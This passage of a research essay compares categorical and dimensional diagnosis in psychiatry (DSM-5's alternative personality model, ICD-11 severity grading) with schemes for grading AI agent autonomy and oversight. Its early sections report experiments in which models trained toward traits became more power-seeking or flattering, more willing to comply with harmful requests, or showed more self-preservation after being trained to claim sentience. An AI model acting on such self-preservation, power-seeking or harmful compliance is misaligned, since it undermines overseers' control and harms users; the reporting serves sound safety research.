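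The choice of measures probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. None of Petrova and Burden's six categories is devoted to excessive refusal, so their scores were less likely to show a trade-off. Petrova and Burden also used one judge throughout, while the eight safety benchmarks used several scoring methods. A general alignment factor may exist among well-known models but no longer appear as a single factor when a benchmark gives lower scores for caution.

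### Changing one trait and measuring the rest

All of these studies compare existing models, so other differences between the models are confounded with date, size and ancestry. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, avoided this by trying to strengthen each of 24 traits, such as narcissism, cooperation and power-seeking, in three models. They used up to four methods: instructions, examples in the prompt, training on 50 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that show the trait. They then measured the effect on the other traits.

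For the factor analysis they used 19 traits and treated the altered versions of each model, between 73 and 89 of them, as a population. Three factors accounted for about half the variation:

- The first combined narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and flattery.
- The second ran from agreeableness and care for the user to punitiveness and spite.
- The third combined honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

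The same three factors appeared in all three models with a similarity of at least 0.92, while the similarity in shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. But two of the models are a base model and a further-trained version of it, so this is closer to two independent replications than three. Self-preservation again had almost no relation to any factor, with a largest loading of −0.07, although theorists often expect it to go with power-seeking.

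These factors can't come from release dates. They could come from the training material, since an answer written to show narcissism will usually show other things as well. Training also shifted models in ways that had little to do with the intended trait. One model became more like its base version almost regardless of what the researchers trained it to do. The average shift creates no correlations by itself, and the researchers subtracted it before the analysis, but some runs may have shifted further than others, and that variation would create correlations.

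The experiment also allows a better test of a shared cause than correlations do. If two traits reflect one underlying quantity, and training either trait changes that quantity, then training each trait should also change the other. This mostly did not happen with training on demonstrations, where the effect of trait A on trait B correlated at only 0.18 with the effect of B on A. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standard units, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by just 0.08, perhaps because it changed something narrower. With reinforcement learning the correlation was 0.56, so how well a shared cause fits depends on the training method.

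The factor loadings also did not reliably predict the side effects of training, and they would have missed two in particular. Training for cooperation, which loads with honesty on the third factor, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 units, although self-preservation had not grouped with other traits in the factor analysis.

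### The missing study of agenticness

No published study appears to have factor-analysed scores on the dimensions of agenticness themselves. The nearest thing is a new scale. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, scored six systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once for how they behave during a task and once for how they behave when nobody is using them. These are the scores during a task:

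| System | Thinking unprompted | Memory over time | Acting on surroundings | Social initiative | Creative initiative | Self-model | Forming goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Hermes Agent | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Manus | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Siri | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

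The scores appear to show a general factor only because of one system, Airi, a companion program that Presgraves built and used for about eleven months. With Airi included, all 21 correlations between the seven columns are positive, and social initiative and self-model correlate perfectly. Without it, those two columns don't vary at all, and memory correlates negatively with each of the other four columns. Presgraves was the only rater, and he scored the other five systems mainly from documentation. He discloses the conflict of interest and calls the scores provisional.

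The scale's most useful feature is its separate score for idle periods. Claude Code averaged 2.29 during a task and 0.57 between tasks, and everything it did while idle followed a schedule a user had set. Presgraves proposes a test in which a researcher removes every trigger and checks whether any activity continues, which standard capability benchmarks don't measure.

A proper study would need several such measures for each dimension, and it could borrow some. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a catalogue of criteria and tests, describes a protocol for checking whether a system keeps to a goal despite ambiguity, distraction and attempts to redirect it. At least two people who had no part in building the systems should score whatever a computer can't count. The systems should come from many families and have release dates close together. Using the figures in the earlier sketch, limiting release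 dates to a six-month period would reduce the false correlation from 0.75 to 0.16.

The researchers should also record each system's general capability and report the results with and without adjusting for it. Suppose that autonomy and goal complexity correlate at 0.6, and that each correlates at 0.7 with capability. With capability held constant, the correlation between them falls to (0.6 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²), or about 0.22. A regulator can use the unadjusted correlation to judge how much one score currently adds to the other. The adjusted correlation is a better guide to whether a system could score high on one and low on the other, as might happen with a model of modest capability that a company has trained to keep working without asking.

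Researchers could test that prediction with an experiment like the one by Hunter and colleagues. They could train copies of one model to work longer before asking for help, then measure whether the copies also set themselves more complex goals or took on more kinds of tasks. If only persistence changed, autonomy should be scored separately, even if it rose and fell with the other properties across every product on the market.

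## Why clinicians still need categories, and who needs them for AI

Even if researchers find the right dimensions and measure them well, somebody still has to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe lithium or let an AI system make payments. Many psychiatrists defend diagnostic categories as useful for such decisions, whether or not the categories exist in nature.

### Clinical utility and validity

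Clinical utility is how well a classification helps clinicians communicate, choose treatment and predict outcomes. *Borderline personality disorder diagnosis in a new key* contrasts it with construct validity, which is whether a diagnosis measures something coherent and matters more to researchers. *Challenge of transforming the diagnostic system of personality disorders* says a useful diagnosis should also meet the needs of patients and policymakers.

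A classification can be useful without marking a real boundary. Postal districts help people deliver letters, although the streets look the same on both sides of the line. A real boundary can also be useless, as it would be if a gene split an illness cleanly into two kinds but doctors treated both with the same drug.

Utility still depends on facts about patients. A label helps a clinician predict relapse only if people with the label relapse more or less often than people without it. *Psychiatric Diagnosis: A Clinical Guide to Navigating Diagnostic Pluralism*, a paper excerpted in Psychiatry at the Margins, defends the diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder on the grounds that, even if neither is a distinct disease, each gives a clinician a rough idea of the patient's risks, likely course and possible treatments. A diagnosis can therefore be useful even if taxometric studies find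 no taxon, so decades of clinical use can't establish that it is a taxon.

### Do decisions need categories?

The argument from decisions to categories is short:

1. Clinicians choose among a few options, such as treating or waiting.
2. Choices of that kind need categories.
3. So diagnosis should be categorical.

The committee planning the next DSM asserts the first premise, that "clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options" (Oquendo, Abi-Dargham and colleagues, 2026, *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*, quoted in Psychiatry at the Margins). This is mostly true, since a clinician must either admit a patient to hospital or not. But some choices are matters of degree, such as the dose of a drug or the time between appointments. Natoli, Murdock and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensional models of personality and a multidimensional framework for treating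 personality pathology*, recommend more structure and a more active therapist as a patient's personality problems become more severe. A therapist can make those adjustments without a yes-or-no diagnosis.

The second premise is weaker. Clinicians do have to decide who gets a treatment and who doesn't, but they can do this by applying a cut-off to a continuous score. Different treatments may also need different cut-offs, as with blood pressure.

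Suppose a questionnaire estimates a patient's chance of still being depressed in six months. A clinic calls anyone with a chance of 10% or more, offers talking therapy from 30% and considers a drug from 50%. The table compares these invented rules with a single diagnosis with a threshold of 30%.

| Chance of still being depressed | Telephone call | Talking therapy | Drug | Single diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
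| 5% | no | no | no | no |
| 20% | yes | no | no | no |
| 40% | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 60% | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A clinician can use the diagnosis to decide who needs therapy, because both have the same threshold. But the diagnosis alone isn't enough to tell which undiagnosed patients to call or which diagnosed patients might need a drug. Three cut-offs on one scale divide patients into four groups, and a yes-or-no label can distinguish only two.

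The number of groups grows quickly when decisions depend on different scales. Hospital admission, for example, may depend more on suicide risk than on the number of depressive symptoms. Four scales with one cut-off each create 2⁴ = 16 groups, and with two cut-offs each they create 3⁴ = 81. Clinicians would not want to learn 81 diagnoses, but they can easily apply a rule to one score at a time.

Clinicians therefore need a cut-off for each decision, but the cut-off can differ between decisions. The clinical guide comes close to this position when it describes the aim of dimensional systems as finding better clinical cut-offs, not abolishing categories. This is notable because Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, and Mark Ruffalo, who co-wrote the commentary defending disease categories, helped write it.

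### Busy clinicians

A more practical defence of categories is that they save time. The psychiatrist Joel Paris, in a commentary in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, warned that clinicians won't make diagnoses that are too complex, and that patients will suffer as a result. He thought clinicians would be interested in a dimension only if they could measure it as practically as blood pressure. The clinical guide raises the same concern about emergency rooms and short appointments.

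The concern is reasonable, since the main questionnaire for the DSM-5 personality traits has 220 questions (Monaghan and Bizumic, 2023, *Dimensional models of personality disorders*). But there is also a 25-question version, and computerised tests that choose each question based on earlier answers have cut testing time by up to 60% in studies of personality traits. Monaghan and Bizumic suggest that in urgent settings a clinician may need only a severity rating and a risk assessment. A single severity rating isn't obviously slower than checking nine criteria.

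The guide also objects that HiTOP doesn't distinguish bipolar depression, which occurs in people who have had mania or a milder form of it, from other depression. The distinction affects which drugs a doctor should prescribe, so this is a serious gap. A profile could include a yes-or-no entry for past mania without making the whole system categorical, much as a doctor notes a previous heart attack next to a blood pressure reading.

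### What else a diagnosis does

Guiding treatment is only one use of a diagnosis, and sometimes not the main one. According to surveys summarised in the clinical guide, most mental health professionals use the DSM or ICD for administration and billing even when they dislike it. Many don't routinely consult the diagnostic criteria.

| Function | What a category provides | Could a profile do it? |
|---|---|---|
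| Communication | A short name that colleagues and families recognise | Yes, with more detail but less quickly |
| Insurance | A code that an insurer can accept or refuse | Yes, with an agreed cut-off |
| Drug approval | A defined group of patients for trials and prescribing | Yes, if trials recruited by score |
| Research recruitment | One entry rule for many studies | Yes, and it would keep more information |
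| Access to services | A test of eligibility | Yes, with an agreed cut-off |
| National statistics | Cases that countries can count in the same way | Yes, after grouping the scores |
| A name for the patient | A word for what is wrong | Only poorly |

Communication looks like the strongest reason to keep categories, but a category name helps only if it fits the patient. Monaghan and Bizumic cite estimates that 21% to 49% of patients with personality disorders don't fit neatly into any specific category. Clinicians used to record them as having a personality disorder "not otherwise specified", which gave colleagues very little information. Even a specific diagnosis may not lead to a specific treatment. According to Natoli and colleagues, researchers have developed treatments for essentially one personality disorder, borderline, and the treatments they have tested work equally well.

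Insurance and drug approval depend more on existing rules than on anything inherent in categories. In *Is a New DSM Necessary, and How Should It Look?* in Psychiatric Times, the psychiatrist John Miller says that the US Food and Drug Administration reasonably wants a clear diagnosis when it evaluates a drug, and that insurers base their decisions on the approval. But DSM diagnoses change, so a patient whose condition is the same may lose access to the same drug because a committee has rewritten a definition.

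The same dependence keeps the current categories in use. Nearly all treatment guidelines and drug approvals refer to them, so the clinical guide concludes that even a clinician who uses HiTOP must also make a DSM or ICD diagnosis. This is a good reason to keep using the categories for now, but a weaker reason to think a new system would need them, because a regulator could have approved drugs for people above a certain score from the start.

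ICD-11 grades personality disorder by severity, so its use will show how far a more dimensional system can do this administrative work. Clark (2025), in *Wherefrom and Whither PD?*, notes that 193 countries have agreed to use ICD codes to report health information. In many of the poorest countries, community health workers and traditional healers provide most of the care, so the descriptions must make sense to people without psychiatric training. Monaghan and Bizumic expect countries to use ICD-11 to compile national statistics, bill for care and allocate treatment.

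A profile of scores is least suited to giving patients a name for their condition. In *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?*, Veldmeijer and van Os (2026) describe thinking in DSM terms as a potential "identity intervention", because a diagnosis can affect how people see themselves. Veldmeijer writes as someone who has received psychiatric care, and van Os as a psychiatrist. A name may bring relief or stigma, and a list of scores seems less likely to bring either, although people do sometimes identify with their position on a trait, as when they call themselves introverts.

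### How clinicians rated the two approaches

Clinicians have compared categories and dimensions directly, mostly for personality disorders. In a 2014 study by Leslie Morey and colleagues, 337 clinicians rated parts of the alternative model in DSM-5 against the older categories. MDedge reports that they found the new model's traits more useful in 14 of 18 comparisons. Psychiatrists and psychologists both preferred the traits for ease of use, communication with patients and planning treatment. The 18 comparisons are not independent evidence, because the same clinicians made all of them.

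*Clinical utility of categorical and dimensional perspectives on personality pathology* (Bornstein and Natoli, 2019) combined 11 such studies, with 103 effect sizes and 2,033 raters. Dimensional models, especially the five-factor model, received better ratings in most areas. The advantage was larger when clinicians rated real patients than written case descriptions, which can leave out the mixed symptoms that make real patients hard to classify.

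Natoli and colleagues report that clinicians preferred dimensions for describing a patient's problems fully, communicating with the patient and planning therapy. The differences in ease of use and simplicity of communication were negligible. Robert Spitzer and his colleagues had defended categories on those two points in 2008. The pooled result doesn't support their defense, but it also doesn't confirm the preference on ease of use in Morey's study.

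In a more recent study described by Monaghan and Bizumic, 163 mental health professionals applied ICD-10's categories and ICD-11's dimensional system to one of their own patients. They rated ICD-11 as slightly easier to use and slightly more useful for planning treatment and communicating with patients and colleagues. In an earlier survey of members of two international associations for the study of personality disorders, most wanted to replace the DSM-IV categories, but most preferred a mixture of categories and dimensions to dimensions alone.

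This is fairly good evidence that clinicians don't find dimensions unworkable for personality disorders. It has little bearing on schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, where categories may be more useful. According to the clinical guide, psychologists seem to find a simplified HiTOP acceptable, with some advantages for complicated cases, but it is unclear what psychiatrists and family doctors would think.

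Ratings of usefulness also don't measure patient outcomes. A clinician may like a rich description that makes no difference to treatment. Monaghan and Bizumic cite a review that identified 1,281 articles on the clinical utility of the alternative model, yet they list trials of treatment outcomes among the research the field needs.

Such a trial could randomly give clinicians either a diagnosis or a profile for each new patient, then compare the patients' outcomes a year later. It would need about 390 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small benefit of 0.2 standard deviations. That would rise to about 570 if each clinician treated ten patients and 5% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between clinicians.

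If all the tested therapies for borderline personality disorder work equally well on average, using trait scores to choose among them may not help much. Some patients could still do better with one therapy than another, and a trial could show whether the scores identify them.

### Yes-or-no choices about AI

People who build, buy, audit and regulate AI systems face similar choices:

| Who decides | A typical choice | A basis for the decision |
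|---|---|---|
| Developer | May the system delete files without asking? | The damage a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it |
| Buyer | May the system handle the company's payroll? | Its reliability at that work and the supervision available |
| Auditor | Does the system stay within its stated level of autonomy? | Tests with the tools and environment it will use |
| Regulator | Does the developer have to meet extra duties? | Likely harm, or something easier to check that goes with it |

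Some of these choices create real categories. A developer switches a permission on or off, so nobody needs taxometrics to find out which systems have it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines five levels by how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept for an agent. At the first, the agent does limited tasks only when a person calls on it. At the third, it carries out several steps while a person supervises and can interrupt or reverse them. At the fifth, the organisation delegates the decisions and sets only the policies. The levels describe what an organisation allows, and somebody still has to judge which level suits a particular system.

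For agents that companies build for their own use, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) instead takes its levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which defines them by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work. At levels 2, 3 and 4 the user is a collaborator, a consultant and an approver, respectively. At level 5 the user is an observer who can only watch the agent or shut it off.

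*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes certificates that would cap an agent's level of autonomy. The developer would give an independent body a working agent and evidence that it stays at or below a stated level. The body would run its own tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. The certificate would cover only a specific set of tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it whenever either changed.

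Assigning a level also requires a cut-off. In the proposed test, the agent first works without help, and the tester then adds kinds of help until the agent's success rate reaches a chosen standard. Suppose an agent completes 62% of its tasks alone, 74% when a user approves or rejects its actions, and 83% when the user also gives advice. The agent is at level 3 if the standard is 80%, level 4 if it is 70%, and level 5 if it is 60%.

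This test also doesn't quite suit a certificate, because it measures the least help an agent needs, while the certificate is supposed to limit what the agent does without asking. A very capable agent designed to always stop for approval could do well without help if the tester removed the approval requirement, and get a higher level than its design allows.

### Different cut-offs for different purposes

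Researchers need categories when they choose which systems to study. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) selected 30 of 95 candidates by turning graded dimensions into an entry rule, much as psychiatric researchers recruit patients by diagnosis. A system had to do most tasks independently, make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be publicly available, easy to set up and useful for general purposes, and to meet at least one criterion for importance, such as having a developer worth $1 billion or more.

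Claude Code qualified for the index because people can use it for general tasks, but GitHub Copilot did not because it only helps with coding. A Waymo car would fail for the same reason, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave it the highest autonomy score of the four systems they scored. The rule makes sense for an index of general-purpose products, but a road safety agency that used it would leave out the systems it most needs to regulate.

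Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect each of their dimensions to a different decision about oversight:

| Dimension | Decision | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How closely to monitor the system | Periodic review | Continuous monitoring, with a way to override it |
| Efficacy | Which safety measures to require | Basic controls | Comprehensive safety measures and an impact assessment |
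| Goal complexity | How to check that it pursues the intended goals | Compare its outputs with its instructions | Study its internal reasoning or use several layers of evaluation |
| Generality | How widely the rules should apply | Rules for one sector | Rules across sectors |

A system with a profile like Waymo's would probably need continuous monitoring and strong safety measures, but the rules could be specific to driving. No single division into agents and non-agents would determine all of these requirements. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mostly describe the two ends of each scale, so a regulator would still have to choose the cut-offs in between.

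Legislators can avoid measuring agenticness by using a simpler proxy. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places its main duties on large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Officials can check revenue far more easily than autonomy, and a company can't reduce it by renaming a product. Revenue also gives some indication of which companies can afford to meet the duties. But it sorts companies instead of systems, so a small company could release a highly autonomous agent and avoid the main duties. If legislators want to cover that case, they will need a second test based on what the system can do.

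### Which functions of a diagnosis have an AI counterpart

Categories help clinicians communicate, and levels can similarly help a seller quickly tell a buyer how much supervision an AI system needs. At present, though, the same number can mean different things on different scales. Staufer and colleagues treat level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale as equivalent to level 2 on the scale based on user roles, so a buyer who hears that a product is "level 3" needs to know which scale the seller is using.

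The index's entry rule determines which systems to include, much as recruitment criteria determine who can join a study. Countries that want to compare how often agents cause accidents would also need an agreed way to count them, as they do for diseases. Insurance is a looser match, because a health insurer usually either covers a treatment or doesn't, while an insurer covering damage by AI systems could raise its price gradually with the score.

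A psychiatric diagnosis can entitle a patient to services and give them a name for what they are going through. Nobody assigns an AI system an autonomy level for either purpose, and a high level usually brings the system more restrictions.

The proposed certificates are the nearest counterpart to drug approval. Each would cover an agent's use with specified tools in a specified environment, as drug approval covers use for a specified condition. Few rules yet depend on a single definition of an agent, so AI regulators can still set separate cut-offs for monitoring, safety measures and permissions. If they tied all of those duties to one definition, they would recreate the problem Miller describes in psychiatry, and revising that definition later could change which companies had to comply even if no product had changed.

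## Systems that combine categories with dimensions

A diagnostic manual can include both categories and dimensions, and psychiatrists have combined them most extensively for personality disorders. The ten traditional personality disorders overlapped heavily and fitted many patients badly, and personality psychologists already had well-studied dimensions that could replace these categories.

### The alternative model in DSM-5

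DSM-5 contains two systems for diagnosing personality disorders. The main text, Section II, lists the ten traditional disorders with criteria for each. Section III, which is for emerging measures and models, contains the AMPD.

A clinician using the AMPD first rates the patient's personality functioning in four areas: identity, self-direction, empathy and intimacy. Ratings run from 0 (little or no impairment) to 4 (extreme impairment), and a diagnosis requires at least a 2 (moderate impairment). The clinician then rates the patient's maladaptive traits. As Clark explains, the model has 25 narrow traits, called facets, in five broad domains. Each domain has three core facets, and the other ten facets add detail.

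| Domain | Core facets |
|---|---|
| Negative affectivity | Emotional lability, anxiousness, separation insecurity |
| Detachment | Withdrawal, anhedonia (little capacity for pleasure), intimacy avoidance |
| Antagonism | Manipulativeness, deceitfulness, grandiosity |
| Disinhibition | Irresponsibility, impulsivity, distractibility |
| Psychoticism | Unusual beliefs and experiences, eccentricity, perceptual dysregulation (odd perceptions) |

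The first four domains correspond roughly to extremely high neuroticism and extremely low extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. A diagnosis requires at least one trait in the pathological range. The problems must also be fairly stable over time and across situations, and the clinician must rule out better explanations, such as another mental disorder, a drug, or what is normal for the patient's age and culture.

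Anyone who meets these conditions has a personality disorder, whether or not a more specific name fits. The AMPD keeps six of the traditional names and defines each by typical impairments and a rule about traits.

| Disorder | Pathological traits required |
|---|---|
| Antisocial | At least 6 of 7 |
| Avoidant | At least 3 of 4, including anxiousness |
| Borderline | At least 4 of 7, including impulsivity, risk taking or hostility |
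| Narcissistic | Both grandiosity and attention seeking |
| Obsessive-compulsive | At least 3 of 4, including rigid perfectionism |
| Schizotypal | At least 4 of 6 |

Patients who fit none of the six receive a diagnosis of "personality disorder, trait specified" and a list of their prominent traits.

Under these rules, as under the old ones, patients with the same diagnosis can still differ widely. The borderline rule allows 63 combinations of traits, compared with 256 combinations of the old criteria, but two patients who each have four of the seven traits may share only one. One might be emotionally unstable, anxious, afraid of separation and impulsive, and the other impulsive, reckless, hostile and depressed. But under the AMPD the clinician also records the traits, so a colleague who reads the whole record can see how the two patients differ.

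### The vote in 2012

The work group that wrote the AMPD meant it to replace the ten disorders, and the DSM-5 task force supported the change. But in December 2012 the American Psychiatric Association's Board of Trustees voted to keep the old disorders in the main text and print the new model in Section III. According to the model's published text, *Alternative DSM-5 Model for Personality Disorders*, the trustees wanted to preserve continuity with clinical practice while introducing a new approach.

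The proposal had critics inside and outside the work group. An early draft dropped narcissistic personality disorder, and the group restored it after clinicians and researchers objected. Two members, John Livesley and Roel Verheul, resigned in 2012 because they thought the proposal was too complicated and poorly supported by evidence. The association's scientific reviewers also wanted the kinds of evidence that Robins and Guze had called for, such as family studies and follow-up of patients, although nobody had put the ten old disorders through the same review. The work group could draw on decades of research, but much of it was about how traits and symptoms correlate.

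Clark, who was in the work group, now thinks Section III was probably the better place for the model in 2013. Researchers had not yet fully tested that version, and she expects that putting an unfamiliar system in the main text would have caused an uproar. The placement gave researchers time to test the model, but it left clinicians little reason to use it, because American insurers rely on codes that correspond to the old disorders.

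### Do the two models identify the same patients?

Clinicians might reasonably worry that a new model would lead them to diagnose different people. Clark, Ro and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Personality disorder coverage, prevalence, and convergence* with 305 psychiatric outpatients and 302 local residents who were not in treatment but had scored above the threshold on a screening questionnaire. Interviewers rated everyone under both models.

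| | Traditional model | AMPD |
|---|---|---|
| People with any personality disorder | 54.5% | 48.9% |
| People with at least one named disorder | 33.3% | 25.2% |
| Share of diagnosed people with no named disorder | 39% | 48% |
| Share of people with a named disorder who had more than one | 45% | 33% |

About 9% of the participants had a personality disorder only under the traditional model and 4% only under the AMPD, so the models agreed on 87%. With these rates, chance alone would produce agreement on about 50%. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.87 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.74.

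The models agreed much less about which disorder a person had. For the six disorders that both models name, kappa ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 and averaged 0.41. For example, 71 people met the traditional criteria for avoidant personality disorder, but only 38 met the AMPD criteria. A patient reassessed under the other model would probably keep a diagnosis of personality disorder but could easily lose the specific diagnosis.

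The last row of the table makes the AMPD look better at reducing comorbidity than it is. The AMPD has six named disorders instead of ten, so people have fewer chances to receive a second diagnosis. For an average pair of disorders, the overlap was 19.8% under the AMPD and 16.8% under the traditional model. Clark and colleagues conclude that the manual could drop the six named disorders and describe patients by their impairment and traits.

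The figure of 0.74 may be too high, because in almost every case the same interviewer made both sets of ratings. Clark and colleagues cite earlier research in which two different interviews for the *traditional* disorders agreed on whether a person had any personality disorder with a median kappa of only 0.33. An independent replication would help, because Lee Anna Clark helped write the AMPD and later led the association's workgroup on revising it.

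### How well clinicians agree

To test reliability, Clark's team had a second interviewer re-rate 54 interviews from recordings. Kappa for any personality disorder was 0.73 under the traditional model and 0.67 under the AMPD. The interviewers agreed well on the overall severity of a patient's traits, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, though this statistic isn't directly comparable with kappa. Kappa was only 0.50 for whether the patient had any pathological trait, because a one-point difference on a single facet could change the answer.

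Steijer, Steingrimsson and colleagues (2025), in *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview*, report much lower agreement on the AMPD. Two clinicians separately interviewed the same 38 outpatients, about two weeks apart on average, and the intraclass correlations for the main scales ranged from 0.1 to 0.56. Separate interviews are a harder test than listening to a recording, since patients may tell two interviewers different things, but they are closer to clinical practice. The raters had little training. One had received four hours of informal instruction, and neither had formal training in the trait interview. All the patients came from a clinic for personality disorders, so they may have differed less from one another than a broader group would, which lowers an intraclass correlation.

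Traditional diagnosis doesn't set a high standard of reliability. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases using the categories in ICD-10, the previous edition of the ICD. Agreement was 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though doctors given the same case read the same description. For a case of emotionally unstable personality disorder, ICD-10's name for the borderline type, 72% chose a personality disorder. These three studies used different tests, so they can't show whether the AMPD is more or less reliable than the categories.

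### Severity in ICD-11

The World Health Organization went further than the American trustees and removed nearly all the named personality disorders from ICD-11. The manual now has one diagnosis, personality disorder, which clinicians grade as mild, moderate or severe. A fourth level, personality difficulty, describes problems too limited to count as a disorder.

ICD-11 and the AMPD grade roughly the same thing, but they use different words for it:

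| AMPD rating | AMPD description | ICD-11 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no impairment | No diagnosis |
| 1 | Some impairment | Personality difficulty |
| 2 | Moderate impairment | Mild personality disorder |
| 3 | Severe impairment | Moderate personality disorder |
| 4 | Extreme impairment | Severe personality disorder |

A clinician who reads "moderate" in a patient's record therefore needs to know which system a colleague used.

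The clinician can add up to five trait qualifiers. Negative affectivity, detachment and disinhibition have the same names as in the AMPD, and dissociality is close to antagonism. The fifth is anankastia, a pattern of perfectionism and rigid self-control. ICD-11 has no psychoticism qualifier because it classes schizotypal disorder with schizophrenia.

Traits are optional in ICD-11 but required in the AMPD. In *ICD-11 classification of personality disorder*, Kim, Tyrer and colleagues (2026) consider this flexibility an advantage. A busy clinician can record that a patient has at least a mild personality disorder and stop there, while a specialist can add severity and traits. Four of the letter's five authors helped develop the ICD-11 system.

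The original plan would have removed borderline personality disorder along with the other traditional disorders. In 2017 members of the main European, North American and international societies for the study of personality disorders objected, partly because most of the tested treatments were for that diagnosis. The World Health Organization then kept part of the diagnosis by adding an optional "borderline pattern" qualifier for patients with marked impulsivity and unstable relationships, self-image and emotions. Somma, Keeley and Bach (2023), in *Community series in ICD-11 personality disorders*, say the qualifier is meant to help patients get access to existing treatments.

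That is a good practical reason to keep the name, but it is not evidence that borderline personality disorder is a taxon. Much of what the qualifier describes also appears in the severity rating and the traits, and Somma and colleagues mention a study that found them to be strongly interconnected. If services offered the same treatments based on severity and traits, the qualifier would be less useful.

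### Adoption by 2026

ICD-11 came into effect in January 2022, but countries are adopting it slowly. King, Bach and Kim (2026), in *Annual Report 2025 WPA Section of Personality Disorder*, report that Scotland is using it and that Finland and Sweden are preparing to do so by 2027. Denmark, Norway and Germany will adopt it later because they first have to reorganise their digital coding systems. Some clinical departments have started using the personality disorder system without waiting for their governments. A questionnaire for measuring the severity of personality disorder exists in 32 languages.

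The United States still uses an adaptation of ICD-10, which it adopted only in 2015. According to Clark, it is unclear when the country will require ICD-11.

In late 2021 the American Psychiatric Association began reconsidering whether a dimensional system should replace the ten personality disorders in the DSM's main text, a question its trustees had decided in 2012. By May 2024 a workgroup was recommending a single diagnosis called "personality disorder", according to Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Steering Committee Considers Dimensional Approach to Personality Disorders* (2024). Kim and colleagues say the revised model would also have a compulsivity domain similar to anankastia, leaving psychoticism as the only major difference from ICD-11.

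John Oldham, who co-chaired the original work group and belongs to the new one, wrote in *Personality Disorders Update* (2025) that the DSM steering committee had approved a draft but the association had not given final approval. *The Dimensions of Personality* (Oldham, 2026), posted in August, describes the work group as still developing its recommendations. The full procedure includes about 45 days of public comment and a review by the association's Assembly, and the Board of Trustees again makes the final decision.

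Some psychiatrists still object to the change. *The Limits of Dimensional Models of Personality Disorder*, a QOSHE column from May 2026, argues that borderline and antisocial personality disorder have strong diagnostic validity and that a syndrome can be real even if its boundaries are fuzzy. The taxometric work on overlapping groups shows that the second point is correct. But a single diagnosis with traits could still describe patients with either syndrome, so opponents also need to show that the named categories add information the traits leave out.

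### The plan for the next DSM

The rest of the DSM may change less. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), published in January, a committee has proposed dividing every assessment into four domains:

- **Contextual factors** include income, culture, physical illness, development, daily functioning and quality of life.
- **Biological factors** include brain scans, genetics and blood tests.
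- **Diagnoses** can be broad, such as psychosis, or specific, such as schizophrenia, depending on how much the clinician knows.
- **Transdiagnostic features** are problems that occur in many disorders. A vice chair of the committee gives irritability, fear and disturbed sleep as examples in Psychiatric Times' *Envisioning a New Diagnostic Manual* (2026).

Öngür, Abi-Dargham and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of DSM*, illustrate the plan with a patient, whose case Awais Aftab summarises in Psychiatry at the Margins:

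| Domain | What the clinician records |
|---|---|
| Contextual factors | Low income, threat of losing a job, physical abuse in childhood, irritable bowel syndrome |
| Biological factors | An overreactive amygdala (a brain region involved in fear) on a scan |
| Diagnoses | Prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder with dissociative symptoms, and alcohol use disorder, each with a severity rating |
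| Transdiagnostic features | Anxiety |

The contextual factors may be the most useful addition. A therapist who knows that a patient may soon lose their job can offer appointments outside working hours and expect some setbacks unrelated to the treatment. The scan has no such use yet, and the committee acknowledges that, with the recent exception of Alzheimer's disease, no biological marker is accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis.

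The patient still has three diagnoses, so the plan records comorbidity without reducing it. A clinician in an emergency room could diagnose only a "trauma-related disorder" until someone had time for a longer interview. That label would cover both prolonged grief and post-traumatic stress disorder, which the DSM puts in the same chapter. Öngür and colleagues expect clinicians to use existing "unspecified" codes for such broad diagnoses. Aftab warns that the word "unspecified" would make these diagnoses look second-rate, as it has in past editions.

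The entry for anxiety is harder to interpret. People with post-traumatic stress disorder are often anxious because of it, so the entry might describe a separate problem or count part of the disorder twice. Aftab considers the plan's idea of a dimension underdeveloped because a severity score is a dimension only in the loosest of the three senses that Hopwood and colleagues distinguished. HiTOP uses the strictest sense, and Aftab suggests printing HiTOP in the manual's appendix.

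Aftab also finds it inexcusable that the plan has no domain for psychological factors such as personality traits. The omission is odd because another group in the same association is trying to move personality traits into the main text. A trait profile might go under diagnoses for patients with a personality disorder, but the plan has no obvious place for the same traits in a patient with depression, even though they could affect the choice of therapy.

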